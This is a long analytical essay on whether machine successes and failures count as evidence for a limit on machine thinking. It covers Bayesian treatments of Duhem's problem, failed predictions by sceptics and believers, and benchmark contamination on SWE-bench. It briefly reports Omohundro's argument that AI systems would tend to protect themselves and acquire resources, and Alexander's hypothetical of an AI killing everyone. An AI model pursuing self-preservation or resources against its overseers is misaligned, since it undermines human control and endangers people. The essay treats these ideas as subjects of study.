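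In *My Bet*, Alexander describes a cycle in which critics name a task that they say requires true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critics move on to a slightly less trivial task. Each success is further evidence against the critics' view only to the extent that they had committed to the claim that the new task requires true intelligence. If they had said that it might not, the success counts little against their view.

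### What if the success was not real?

The calculations so far assume that the model really did the task, but in practice we have only a report of success, which can be wrong. The model's training data might have contained the answers, someone might have marked the test badly, or the system might not have been the kind the sceptic meant.

Suppose that when no real success occurs, there is still a 10% chance that a spurious one is recorded. The chance of a reported success is then 0.1 if H and A are both true, and 0.55 otherwise. After the report, the probability of H falls to 0.54 instead of 0.48. The difference is much greater if P(A) is 0.95, in which case the probability of H falls to 0.34 instead of 0.10. Someone who was nearly certain that the machine couldn't do the task therefore has good reason to suspect the test first. That suspicion is reasonable only while there is a realistic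 chance of a spurious result, and further testing can reduce that chance.

If the errors were independent, five reported successes on separate tests would almost eliminate this possibility. The probability of H would then return to 0.48, even if all five tests shared a single linking assumption. Repetition guards against accidental errors but doesn't show whether the assumption was true. Repetition also doesn't help if the model trained on a web page that contained all five tests.

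The chance of a spurious success varies a lot between cases. Marcus's problems were public before GPT-4 came out, so contamination is at least possible. By contrast, Bryan Caplan gave GPT-4 an A on an economics exam that, as Aaronson points out in *On overexcitable children*, became public only after the training data ended. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) describes a useful check for contamination. A model's score on one test often predicts its score on similar tests, so a large drop on a similar test can be a sign that the first was contaminated.

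A perfect score can be suspicious. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) imagines a subject guessing a thousand cards correctly in the best-controlled test of extrasensory perception. Even believers say the ability is delicate and conditions are never ideal, so this result would be better evidence of cheating than of the ability. Similarly, if a model matched every answer in a key that contained mistakes, one should suspect it had seen the key.

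Believers in machine intelligence need linking assumptions too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a good score on mathematics problems is reported as an ability to reason mathematically. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a high score means little without reason to think it carries over to related real tasks, and that there is rarely such reason. If so, a sceptic should lower P(A) for many benchmarks, but a believer must also claim less when a machine passes them.

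### Dorling on dividing the blame

The rule 1 − P(A) assumes that success is equally likely in every case that allows it. Jon Dorling, who proposed the standard Bayesian solution to Duhem's problem in 1979, showed how much the result can change when that assumption is false.

Dorling's example is a slow acceleration of the moon. Laplace had derived it from Newton's theory, and astronomers hailed the result as a triumph. Then Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, which meant that the same observations conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment and blamed an auxiliary hypothesis, that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter. Dorling argues that their reaction was rational, even though it looks like prejudice.

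He gives Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6. If the auxiliary hypothesis is false, the observation is about equally likely on Newton's theory and on its rivals. If it is true, Newton's theory rules the observation out, but so do nearly all the rivals. Only about 2% of the belief that scientists gave to rival theories, Dorling estimates, went to ones that could produce the effect. Leaving out a factor that cancels, the calculation is:

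P(E | Newton) = 0.4

P(E | not Newton) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.412

The likelihood ratio is 0.97, so the probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.900 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary hypothesis falls from 0.6 to 0.003. The auxiliary hypothesis falls much further even when it starts out more probable. When Dorling reverses the two starting figures, Newton's theory falls from 0.6 to 0.56 and the auxiliary hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.07. Newton's theory falls so little because its serious rivals could not explain the observation any better.

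He contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories mostly led people to expect the improvement that occurred, so the failed prediction counted heavily against Marx's theory. For cases like this, where the rivals predict the result, Dorling's formula is 1 − P(A).

Some of the famous AI cases look more like Newton's moon. Even if there is no divide, today's machines may still be far from strong cognition, in which case they will probably fail for now at any task that requires it. In Vera's example, we can represent this by lowering the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.05 in the row where H is false and A is true, and keeping the other rows the same. After a success, the probability of H then falls only from 0.70 to 0.67, while the probability of A falls from 0.60 to 0.04.

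That seems the right way to treat Deep Blue. Hardly anyone who rejected a divide in 1997 thought a chess program had already reached general intelligence. Deep Blue's victory was therefore strong evidence against Hofstadter's assumption that unbeatable chess requires general intelligence, but very weak evidence about whether machines could ever have it. The same defence is weaker for the language models of 2026. Many people who reject the divide think these systems already do some real reasoning, so they would not be surprised when one succeeds at a task that requires reasoning.

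The details of a success can matter more than the success itself. Suppose a model solves ordinary cryptic crosswords but fails whenever a setter invents a new kind of clue. Vera might give this pattern a 40% chance if H is true and crosswords need only learned conventions, and a 10% chance if H is false. Her likelihood ratio is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1, or 1.6, so her probability for H rises from 0.70 to 0.79 even though her prediction failed. Dorling's paper includes cases like this, in which a theory makes a false prediction but its rivals explain the result even less well.

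Mayo objects that anyone who swaps all the numbers between the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis will reach the opposite verdict, so the calculation records opinions without finding the error. The objection is fair, since Vera can't discover whether crosswords require understanding by calculating with her own degrees of confidence. But if two people disagree about what a success means, they can at least write down their numbers to see whether they differ over the linking assumption or over what to expect without a limit.

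### Strevens's alternative and its critics

Michael Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that the standard solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. He offers another Bayesian solution, which isolates what one learns from the bare fact that a theory and its auxiliary hypothesis cannot both be true. In the notation used here, and with H and A independent, the new probability of H is:

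P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

For Vera this gives 0.28 / 0.58, or 0.48, the same answer as before, because her table also removed one row and kept the others in proportion. But for the moon, Strevens's formula lowers the probability of Newton's theory to 0.78 and that of the auxiliary hypothesis to 0.13, compared with 0.897 and 0.003 on Dorling's method. Strevens's formula doesn't take into account that nearly all of the rivals to Newton's theory had the same difficulty.

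Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is far stronger than it looks. It assumes that the result bears on the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis only by ruling out their combination. Few real results are like that. Deep Blue's victory, for example, was easier to explain if fast search could win at chess than if chess required general intelligence, whether or not one believed in a divide. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two solutions and also favors Dorling's. Strevens's formula still seems a reasonable starting point for someone who has no idea how likely success was in each remaining case, but anyone who has some idea should use it.

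### When a prediction carries no weight

If a success lowers belief in a limit, a failure must raise it. When a model fails to solve Vera's crosswords, her probability for H rises from 0.70 to 0.79. Before the test, she expected success with probability 0.29 and failure with probability 0.71. With those weights, her probabilities for H after a success (0.48) and after a failure (0.79) must average to her original 0.70, and they do. Nobody can consistently count a model's failures as evidence for a limit while treating its successes at the same tasks as irrelevant.

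In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Steven Pinker says he sees the challenges Marcus and Ernest Davis set for language models as a way to investigate whether human language works like GPT-3, rather than as long bets on which their case has to rest. He counts the model's failures of common sense as one form of evidence that human language works differently. Successes must then be at least weak evidence that it works the same way. They might not be strong evidence, since Pinker is asking about human minds, and a machine can match a human ability by other means, as an aeroplane flies without working like a bird.

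How much a failure counts depends on how likely success would have been without a limit, even though this chance cancels out for a success:

| Chance of success if nothing forbids it | H after a success | H after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

A model's failure is strong evidence for a limit if it surprised people who reject the limit, but almost no evidence if everyone expected it. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of testing a model's grasp of grammar by asking it to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The model may respond correctly to grammar when it processes text and still be bad at giving explicit judgements. Where such failures are common, they would occur with or without a limit, so they should count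 for less.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus offered Alexander a bet on GPT-4's reasoning failures. Alexander declined because he expected the failures too, so the bet could settle little. Suppose the chance of such failures was 99% if there is a divide and 95% if there is not. Finding them would raise the probability of H from 0.70 to 0.71. Finding none would have lowered it to 0.32, but neither man thought that at all likely.

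Both could therefore feel vindicated when GPT-4 came out. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus called it amazing but also a failure, because it had not solved the core problems of truthfulness and reliability. He later reissued his essay of predictions for GPT-4 with "GPT-5" substituted throughout and little else changed, and presented this as a sign of how well the original had held up. But someone who expected each model to be better than the last and still far from perfect could have made many of the same predictions. The reissued essay also contains a more informative prediction, that trustworthy AI will need new architectures with explicit knowledge and models of the world at their core. The two did disagree about this, since Alexander thought such a redesign was probably unnecessary.

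### Forecasts with dates

If H and A are both true, a language model will never do the task, whether by 2030 or any other date. A forecast of "not before 2030" derived from H and A fails in the same way as the undated claim, and the same rule applies. The rule does not apply if the date came from somewhere else, such as hardware prices.

Suppose two forecasters both give H a probability of 0.70 and a model a 5% chance of doing some task within a year. The first thinks the companies have little interest in the task, and would say 5% with or without a limit. The second would say 15% if she were sure there was no limit, but says 5% because she thinks one probably exists. If the model does the task, the first should keep H at 0.70, while the second should lower it to 0.10. Because their published forecasts were identical, one would have to ask each forecaster beforehand what they would predict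 if they were certain that no limit existed.

Caplan's bet about his economics exams shows how a dated forecast can change someone's mind without bearing directly on a limit. Aaronson reports that after GPT-4's first A, with the bet still formally open, Caplan said publicly that he had been wrong. "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades", he wrote. "GPT-4 is the wolf." He had changed his mind about how much to trust claims of rapid progress, which is a reasonable response to one early A and doesn't require any view about whether machine thinking has a limit in principle.

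## Does a record of failed predictions discredit the next one?

Critics have said that machines could not play chess well, work out what a pronoun refers to, or add two numbers, and machines have since done all three. Many people conclude that machines will probably also do whatever the critics name next. This is a track-record argument, which bases our trust in a new claim on how often earlier claims of the same type failed. People can use it without examining the new claim, which makes it quick to use and easy to misuse. Sceptics have their own version, because believers in machine intelligence have also promised many things that did not arrive on time.

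### Gwern's case against the experts

Gwern (2020) made a forceful version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The essay defends the view that intelligence comes from applying simple neural networks and learning methods to varied data on a large enough scale. He writes that in the mid-2010s, eminent researchers routinely argued that the excitement about neural networks was excessive and that brute force could not work. They were wrong, he adds, and he knew of few who had admitted it. A few people had been right, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that enough computing power to rival a human would become affordable in the 2020s.

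Gwern then challenges anyone still certain that artificial general intelligence has almost no chance of arriving within a few decades. Gwern asks whether they predicted in writing what GPT-3 could do, what specific task or number would change their minds, and how the world would look different if these systems were not on a path to success.

He counts his own predictions among the failures. He was highly sceptical of scaling in 2004, and even in 2020 he expected the gains to start shrinking at around 100 billion weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the gains had not started to shrink. Carlini (2025) similarly admits in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he had been fairly sure that training on next-token prediction would never produce an internal model of the world, or coherent text for more than a few paragraphs.

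According to Gwern, AI researchers' public comments on risk are meaningless because they would make the same comments whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. In the terms of the previous section, their comments have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they are not evidence for the opposite view either. If Gwern is right about the experts, we should ignore their confidence and look at their arguments.

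To conclude that machines will probably do the next task, we would need an unbiased count of how often tasks that critics called impossible turned out to be possible, and such a count is much harder to get than it seems.

### Laudan's discarded theories

Philosophers of science have long discussed an argument with the same form. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists have since abandoned. They included the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and the theory that a substance called the ether carries light. Many philosophers draw a "pessimistic induction" from such lists, reasoning that if so many successful theories turned out to be false, today's probably will too.

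Laudan's examples more directly support the narrower conclusion that we shouldn't infer that a theory is true just because it is successful. They don't show that any current theory is false. Similarly, a list of failed limits is a reason not to infer that a limit on machines is real just because experts find it obvious. This may weaken the case for such limits more than Laudan's list weakens the case for physics, because caloric theory at least explained and predicted experimental results, while many supposed limits had little in their favour except that they seemed obvious.

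A common reply to Laudan is that scientists have tested today's theories far better than earlier ones, so the earlier ones are an unfair sample. Sceptics can similarly reply that a critic in 2026 can study working language models, which a critic in 1965 could not do. This reply helps only if the critic's argument uses what researchers have learned since 1965.

### Failed claims get the publicity

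Suppose critics make 100 predictions, each naming a task that machines will not do within ten years. Ten years later, machines have done 20 of the tasks. People like to retell confident predictions that failed, so writers mention 90% of the failed predictions but only 10% of those that held.

| | Claims made | Claims that writers mention |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 20 | 18 |
| Held | 80 | 8 |
| Share that failed | 20% | 69% |

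A reader of these writers would think that critics are usually wrong, when they were right four times out of five. The true odds of failure are 20 to 80, or 0.25, but a failed prediction is nine times as likely to be mentioned as a successful one. This raises the apparent odds to 2.25, which is a failure rate of 69%. Anyone who knew the ratio between the two rates of mention could divide the apparent odds by it to recover the true odds, but nobody seems to have measured it for claims about AI.

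The same bias affects the choice of forecasters to praise. Gwern picks out Moravec and a few others because they turned out to be right. To judge whether their method was good, we would also need to know how many people extended a trend in the same way and were wrong.

Perfect memory would not fully solve the problem. A machine that does X refutes the claim that machines can never do it, but only a proof could confirm that claim. A list of the undated "never" claims that experience has settled will therefore contain only failures, even if most such claims are correct. The bias favors believers, whose claim that machines will one day do X can come true but can never fail. A fair count has to use claims with dates or include the ones that are still open. The forecasting studies described earlier fixed their questions in advance, but they mostly measured errors about the speed of progress.

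### Which claims belong in the record?

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, quote a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the Boeing 247, which held ten people. They also cite the prediction, based on the law of conservation of energy, that no perpetual-motion machine will ever work. Both are claims that engineers can never do something, but only the prediction about perpetual motion has held.

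AI presents a similar choice. Claims that no machine will ever do some task have a poor reputation, but claims that one particular design will not lead to general intelligence have done much better. The programs that many researchers wrote in the 1960s, which followed explicit rules, never handled ordinary language well. Carlini recalls that expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules, did not lead to general intelligence either. Machines often got past a supposed barrier only after researchers had changed the design.

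Someone like Byrnes, who thinks that AI will eventually become very powerful but that language models won't, would prefer this second class. But it also contains clear failures, such as Bender and Koller's claim about "Three plus five" and LeCun's about the object on the table, which were both about models trained on text. We have no rule for deciding which class is the right one, so anyone who quotes a failure rate should say which claims they counted and why the new claim resembles them.

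### Many claims, few assumptions

The most useful way to compare a new prediction with failed ones is by the reasons behind them. As the previous section showed, failed predictions that rest on one belief count for little more than a single failure. Many of the famous claims come from a few critics and a few ideas, such as the idea that a system trained only on text can have no model of the world.

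A single clear failure of an idea may be enough to make us doubt a new claim that relies on it, but even many failures may be irrelevant to a claim that relies on something else. For instance, some sceptics expect language models to learn poorly from experience because their weights stay fixed after release. That reason doesn't depend on whether arithmetic or pronouns require understanding, so failed predictions about those tasks are hardly evidence against it.

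An optimistic prediction about AI could still be wrong even if sceptics have often been wrong before. In 2022 Gwern predicted, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that continual learning would simply happen if developers kept training large models while people used them. He later added a note that research still strongly supported the prediction but that nobody was using continual learning in practice. Only experiments with continual learning can show whether he is right.

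### Perhaps the hard tasks are still to come

Machines tend to do the easier tasks first, so the tasks that remain are not a random sample. On an exam that gets harder as it goes, a student who has answered the first thirty questions correctly may still get the next one wrong. Carlini argues that language models could still face larger hurdles than the few they have passed. He still believes that something fundamental will get in the way of exponential improvement, but he admits that he doesn't know what it will be, and that his only evidence is the vague point that anything scaled up this far tends to run into unexpected problems.

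Gwern agrees that what remains is harder. On his account, a network in training first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words go together. Later it has to keep track of facts across a long passage, such as whether a character is still alive, and work out causes. Each of these later skills improves the network's average prediction accuracy only slightly, so the training signal for it is weak. Gwern still expects scale to be enough, but he lists ways it might not have been. For example, learning to reason might have taken more text than exists.

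This objection is a good reason not to assume that the successes will continue forever, but it is less useful for predicting where they will stop. If "hard" just means "not done yet", a sceptic can raise the objection after every success, and no result could count against it. It becomes informative only when the sceptic has a separate reason to think that the remaining tasks are different in kind. People have also been bad at ranking tasks by difficulty, and many expected chess to be among the last tasks machines would master.

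Even if progress stopped, the cause might not be a limit in principle. Carlini compares AI with the American space programme, whose budget grew about fortyfold in its first seven years. Astronauts landed on the moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has landed there since. The government had cut the funding, though no physical barrier prevented a return.

### Promises that machines did not keep

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, gave a talk that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them:

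- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

They had some grounds for optimism. They and a colleague had written a program that proved theorems, another program played a fair game of checkers, and a computer in Illinois had composed music. But none of the four predictions came true by its deadline. Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997, thirty years late and, as Conversable Economist notes, on vastly more powerful hardware.

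In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where he had published the chess prediction (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons, joking that some people never seem to learn. He may have meant that they were right about the direction of progress. But their deadline was "within ten years", and a sceptic who defended a failed prediction like this would get little sympathy.

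Other believers also made predictions that failed. In a 1970s prediction that Carlini quotes, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Many executives promised that driverless cars would be everywhere by now, and some of their companies, such as Cruise, have given up.

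A sceptic can therefore also argue from a track record that machines probably face a limit, because believers keep promising general intelligence and it keeps not arriving. Those failed promises are a good reason to distrust the next predicted date, but they are far from enough to show that machines probably face a limit.

As the previous section showed, a failed prediction is strong evidence for a limit only if success was likely without one. People who know how often predicted dates for AI have been missed had little reason to expect machines to meet the next one, even without a limit. A worse record of predictions by believers in machine thinking therefore makes another missed date weaker evidence for a limit.

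Most missed dates also have ordinary explanations. Machines were far too slow in 1957. A radiologist does more than read scans, and hospitals need to know who is responsible for a mistake. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, years later than promised, which suggests that the delay was not due to a limit in principle. Gwern, though confident about scaling, predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that there would be no major progress in self-driving cars, because cars could not run the largest models and the companies were averse to risk.

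### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of such promises. He later adopted the term "first step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had used it for the mistake of treating an early success as the first step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus wrote that climbing a hill doesn't assure anyone that they will reach the sky if they keep going.

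He was right that early success is weak evidence of eventual success, but this doesn't show that eventual success is impossible. We know that nobody can climb to the moon because physics explains why. Carlini uses a similar example, building ever taller towers to reach the moon, and points out that nobody has found a comparable law for language models.

Dreyfus (1965) did offer an explanation. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that digital programs leave out three things that people do: staying aware of what is in the background of their attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and claimed that two of them depend on these abilities. Significant progress on those two, he thought, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing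 prototype.

Armstrong and colleagues find much of this astonishingly perceptive for 1965. Dreyfus predicted that the era's optimism would fade, and he identified a cycle in which early success led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He saw that ambiguity and context would cause serious trouble for language programs. He was also often right for the right reasons. His main mistake was pushing his conclusions too far. He thought computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that nobody could do anything "directly" towards building intelligent machines. According to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, he advised researchers to aim instead for a partnership in which computers did what they were good at and people did the rest.

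Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert 1968). He ridiculed the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robot arms have since done. He also thought Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess was thoroughly muddled. His most important complaint was that Dreyfus treated being unable to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that none could. This is a fair criticism of many claims about limits, including more recent ones.

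Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms fit one school of AI much better than the other. He and his brother Stuart later described the two schools, one that used logic and symbols and another that used statistics and modelled itself on the brain. The early optimists mostly belonged to the first, and nobody ever managed to write down human know-how as a complete set of rules. Language models come from the second, so nobody has to write the rules down. But they still run on digital computers, and they often cope well with ambiguity. Dreyfus had good evidence against one way of programming and treated it as evidence against digital computers in general. Turing had warned against this kind of generalisation fifteen years earlier.

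### The 2014 case studies

Armstrong and colleagues examined five cases, including Dreyfus. They tried to judge each prediction by what people knew when it was made, and then by what happened.

The first case was the proposal for the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They were experts, among them Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and they had divided the problem sensibly into parts. Dreyfus, who contradicted them, was an outsider with no technical background. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that trusting the organisers over Dreyfus would have been a mistake, although a reasonable person in 1965 would have done so.

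That verdict depends partly on when one checks. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could write that nobody had completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. Machines now use language fluently and solve very hard mathematical problems. The Dartmouth schedule still looks absurd, but the organisers' conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence looks much more plausible than it did in 2014, and Dreyfus's demand for a different sort of computer looks less justified.

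Searle's Chinese room argument does not rule out any machine behaviour, but Armstrong and colleagues drew predictions from the intuitions behind it. One, which they count as correct, was that researchers would not succeed by giving symbols names like "block" and then crediting their programs with understanding blocks. Another was that a project built from brain-like parts would be more likely to succeed than one that used standard programming. To get this prediction, they had to assume that understanding is harder to imitate for a system that doesn't have it, which is not part of Searle's argument. They thought it too early to judge the prediction, and it is still hard to score because today's neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain but run as ordinary software.

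Armstrong and colleagues split the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues considered this impressive, since many of the predictions were quite specific. But reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 and 127 of 147 predictions correct. His method of extending trends in computing worked fairly well, but he overestimated his success.

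The last case was Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever goals their designers gave them. Armstrong and colleagues found strong support for the claim that this could happen, but thought extra assumptions were needed to show that it very probably would. They also made a small track-record argument. Critics had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and proponents of Omohundro's argument had found a flaw each time. So the next easy answer probably has a flaw too, and nobody should rely on it before others have examined it carefully. They stress that this proves nothing about the danger itself. We can use a track record in this way to judge how much checking a new claim needs before we accept it.

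Five cases are a tiny sample, and Armstrong and colleagues chose them because they were famous. They also drew on 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of these put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern, and experts disagreed with one another about as widely as non-experts did. Dates like these contain very little information, so we would not expect to learn much about machine thinking from the fact that many have passed.

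### Judging which tasks are hard

The Dartmouth organisers and Hofstadter made opposite mistakes for a similar reason. They judged how hard something would be for a machine partly by how hard it is for people. Computers were already doing calculations that only gifted people could do, so the organisers saw no reason to expect ordinary language to be much harder. Hofstadter thought that beating everyone at chess would take general intelligence, as it might in a person.

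In 1988 Moravec observed that making computers do well on intelligence tests or at checkers was comparatively easy, but giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that this pattern can predict which problems will be hard, because he thinks it mostly reflects which ones researchers found worth working on. If he is right, we know even less about which problems will be hard than Moravec thought.

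The track record therefore justifies giving a low probability to any linking assumption based only on how a task seems to people. But the less we trusted the assumption, the less we learn when a machine does the task. People who expect machines to do the next supposedly impossible task because sceptics have so often been wrong should therefore be less impressed when a machine does it.

We can also learn something about a particular person from their record, though usually less than we would like. Armstrong and colleagues cite research showing that how well experts judge depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when similar problems recur and they quickly find out whether they were right, and forecasting AI offers very little of either. A good record on one subject may also not carry over to another. Gwern was right about how far language models would improve, but in 2022 he predicted that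 the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to powerful models. ChatGPT came out that November, and the companies rushed to compete. He calls this his most important wrong prediction in his later notes to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*.

The record gives us much less reason to distrust an argument that doesn't depend on how hard a task seems. If Guerzhoy is right, van Rooij and colleagues' proof that learning human-like behaviour is infeasible has a gap in one of its steps, and it would have that gap even if every earlier sceptic had been right.

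## How do sceptics reclassify an achievement, and when are they right?

When a machine learns to do something that once seemed to take intelligence, people often decide that the task never required it. Writers on the subject call this the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an "odd paradox": other fields absorbed whatever AI researchers got working, which left AI with only the problems that nobody had solved. People once regarded reading printed text and recognising speech as core problems of AI, but now regard them as ordinary engineering. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks linked the change to understanding, saying that once people know how a system works, they call it "just computation".

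A machine's success at a task is not by itself a good reason to reclassify the task, since that success is what needs explaining. The machine's method can be a good reason, but the sceptic has to say what the method leaves out. It isn't enough that the method is mechanical and that we understand it. If neuroscientists one day explain every step by which a person recognises a face, we shouldn't conclude that the person wasn't thinking.

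People may also have a motive for reclassifying. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment by Monin and Santoro in which about 800 people read an article about either AI or trees, then rated how essential 20 traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. So news about AI can change what people consider essentially human. They may still be right, because a new kind of machine could reasonably draw attention to what sets us apart from it. The participants also weren't judging whether any particular task requires understanding.

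Sceptics' replies to a machine's success mostly take one of five forms, and each depends on something that other people can check.

### "The task never needed strong cognition"

Chess is the standard example. Deep Blue considered its possible moves, the opponent's possible answers, its own answers to those, and so on. It used a formula to score the positions at the end of these sequences, and chose the move that led to the best position it could force. It examined many millions of positions a second, whereas good human players examine far fewer and rely on judgement, so it was natural to assume that chess requires judgement. The sceptic's reply is well supported here, because engineers can describe the whole method and it includes nothing like general intelligence.

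One objection is that sceptics could say this about any success, since a machine always uses some mechanical method. Scott Alexander added in 2022 that if chess doesn't take general intelligence, machines without general intelligence can do much more than people expected, and we don't know what their limits are. He imagined alien archaeologists who find that an AI killed everyone on Earth, and who conclude from its training data that it was only imitating Caesar and Alexander the Great. They might be right that it had no true intelligence, but it was still able to kill everyone.

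One can check the reply by changing the task so that the suspected shortcut stops working but the human ability still works. Suppose the organiser of a chess match announces that bishops may no longer move backwards. A strong human player would play worse for a while but still sensibly. Deep Blue could not have processed the announcement, and its programmers would have had to rewrite part of the program, which supports reclassifying chess.

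The same check is harder to apply to language models, because nobody wrote down their method or can simply read it off the weights. A sceptic who says a language model "only" matches patterns is therefore guessing. The guess becomes useful if the sceptic also predicts which altered tasks the model will fail.

Some sceptics name a harder task when they reclassify an easier one. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, wrote that the contest does not test the most important skills in original research. That is a reasonable distinction, and it told readers what further evidence to look for. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks.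 Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes him celebrating a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". Knuth said that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days", not that the problem must have been easier than he thought. One solved problem doesn't show that a model can do research routinely, and Knuth had chosen the question himself, but it is the kind of evidence that the olympiad could not provide.

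### "The answers were in the training data"

Sceptics often attribute a high score to contamination. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, shows both how justified this suspicion can be and how far it extends. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 500 problems in 2024 with the help of software engineers. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault in real software and the code from before the fault was fixed. The model writes a fix, which is checked against tests that the model can't see. Because the software is public, the original human fixes are public too.

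In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how its staff looked for leaked answers. They gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the official fix, and let it spend 15 turns trying to get a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to output material they had memorised. All three models reproduced at least some fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini recited details of both word for word when given only a problem's identification number.

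OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written working mentioned that the software's developers had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. This outside knowledge helped it pass the tests, although a programmer who knew the software well might have remembered the same thing.

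The audit also found many errors that made models look worse. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict. One problem's tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so they rejected correct fixes that used any other name.
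- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages amount to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that programmed perfectly but could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. With so little room left, any further gain could easily have come from remembering what the tests required. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that improvements on the benchmark had stopped meaning much. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now also carries the label "Flawed".

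A sceptic who concludes that the models can't really program goes well beyond this evidence. OpenAI found signs that models do better on problems they have seen, but it did not report how many of their correct fixes came from memory. A model that can recite one fix may have worked out many others.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same probing had found fewer and milder leaks. It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public problems as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. The best score on the public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That top score means about 587 problems solved, but the automated review left only 531 unflagged, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of the problems it had flagged. Some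 had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. For the others, the model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements, and the score doesn't show which.

New problems, like those in Caplan's economics exam, are a much better check. Knuth's problem is better still, because he did not know the answer himself. Where the training data are secret, outsiders can't check for leaks directly. Marcus said in 2022 that OpenAI might have added his published questions to GPT-3's training data, but he couldn't tell whether it had. The company could have settled the matter by letting him try new questions on the model, but he says it promised him access in 2020 and never gave it.

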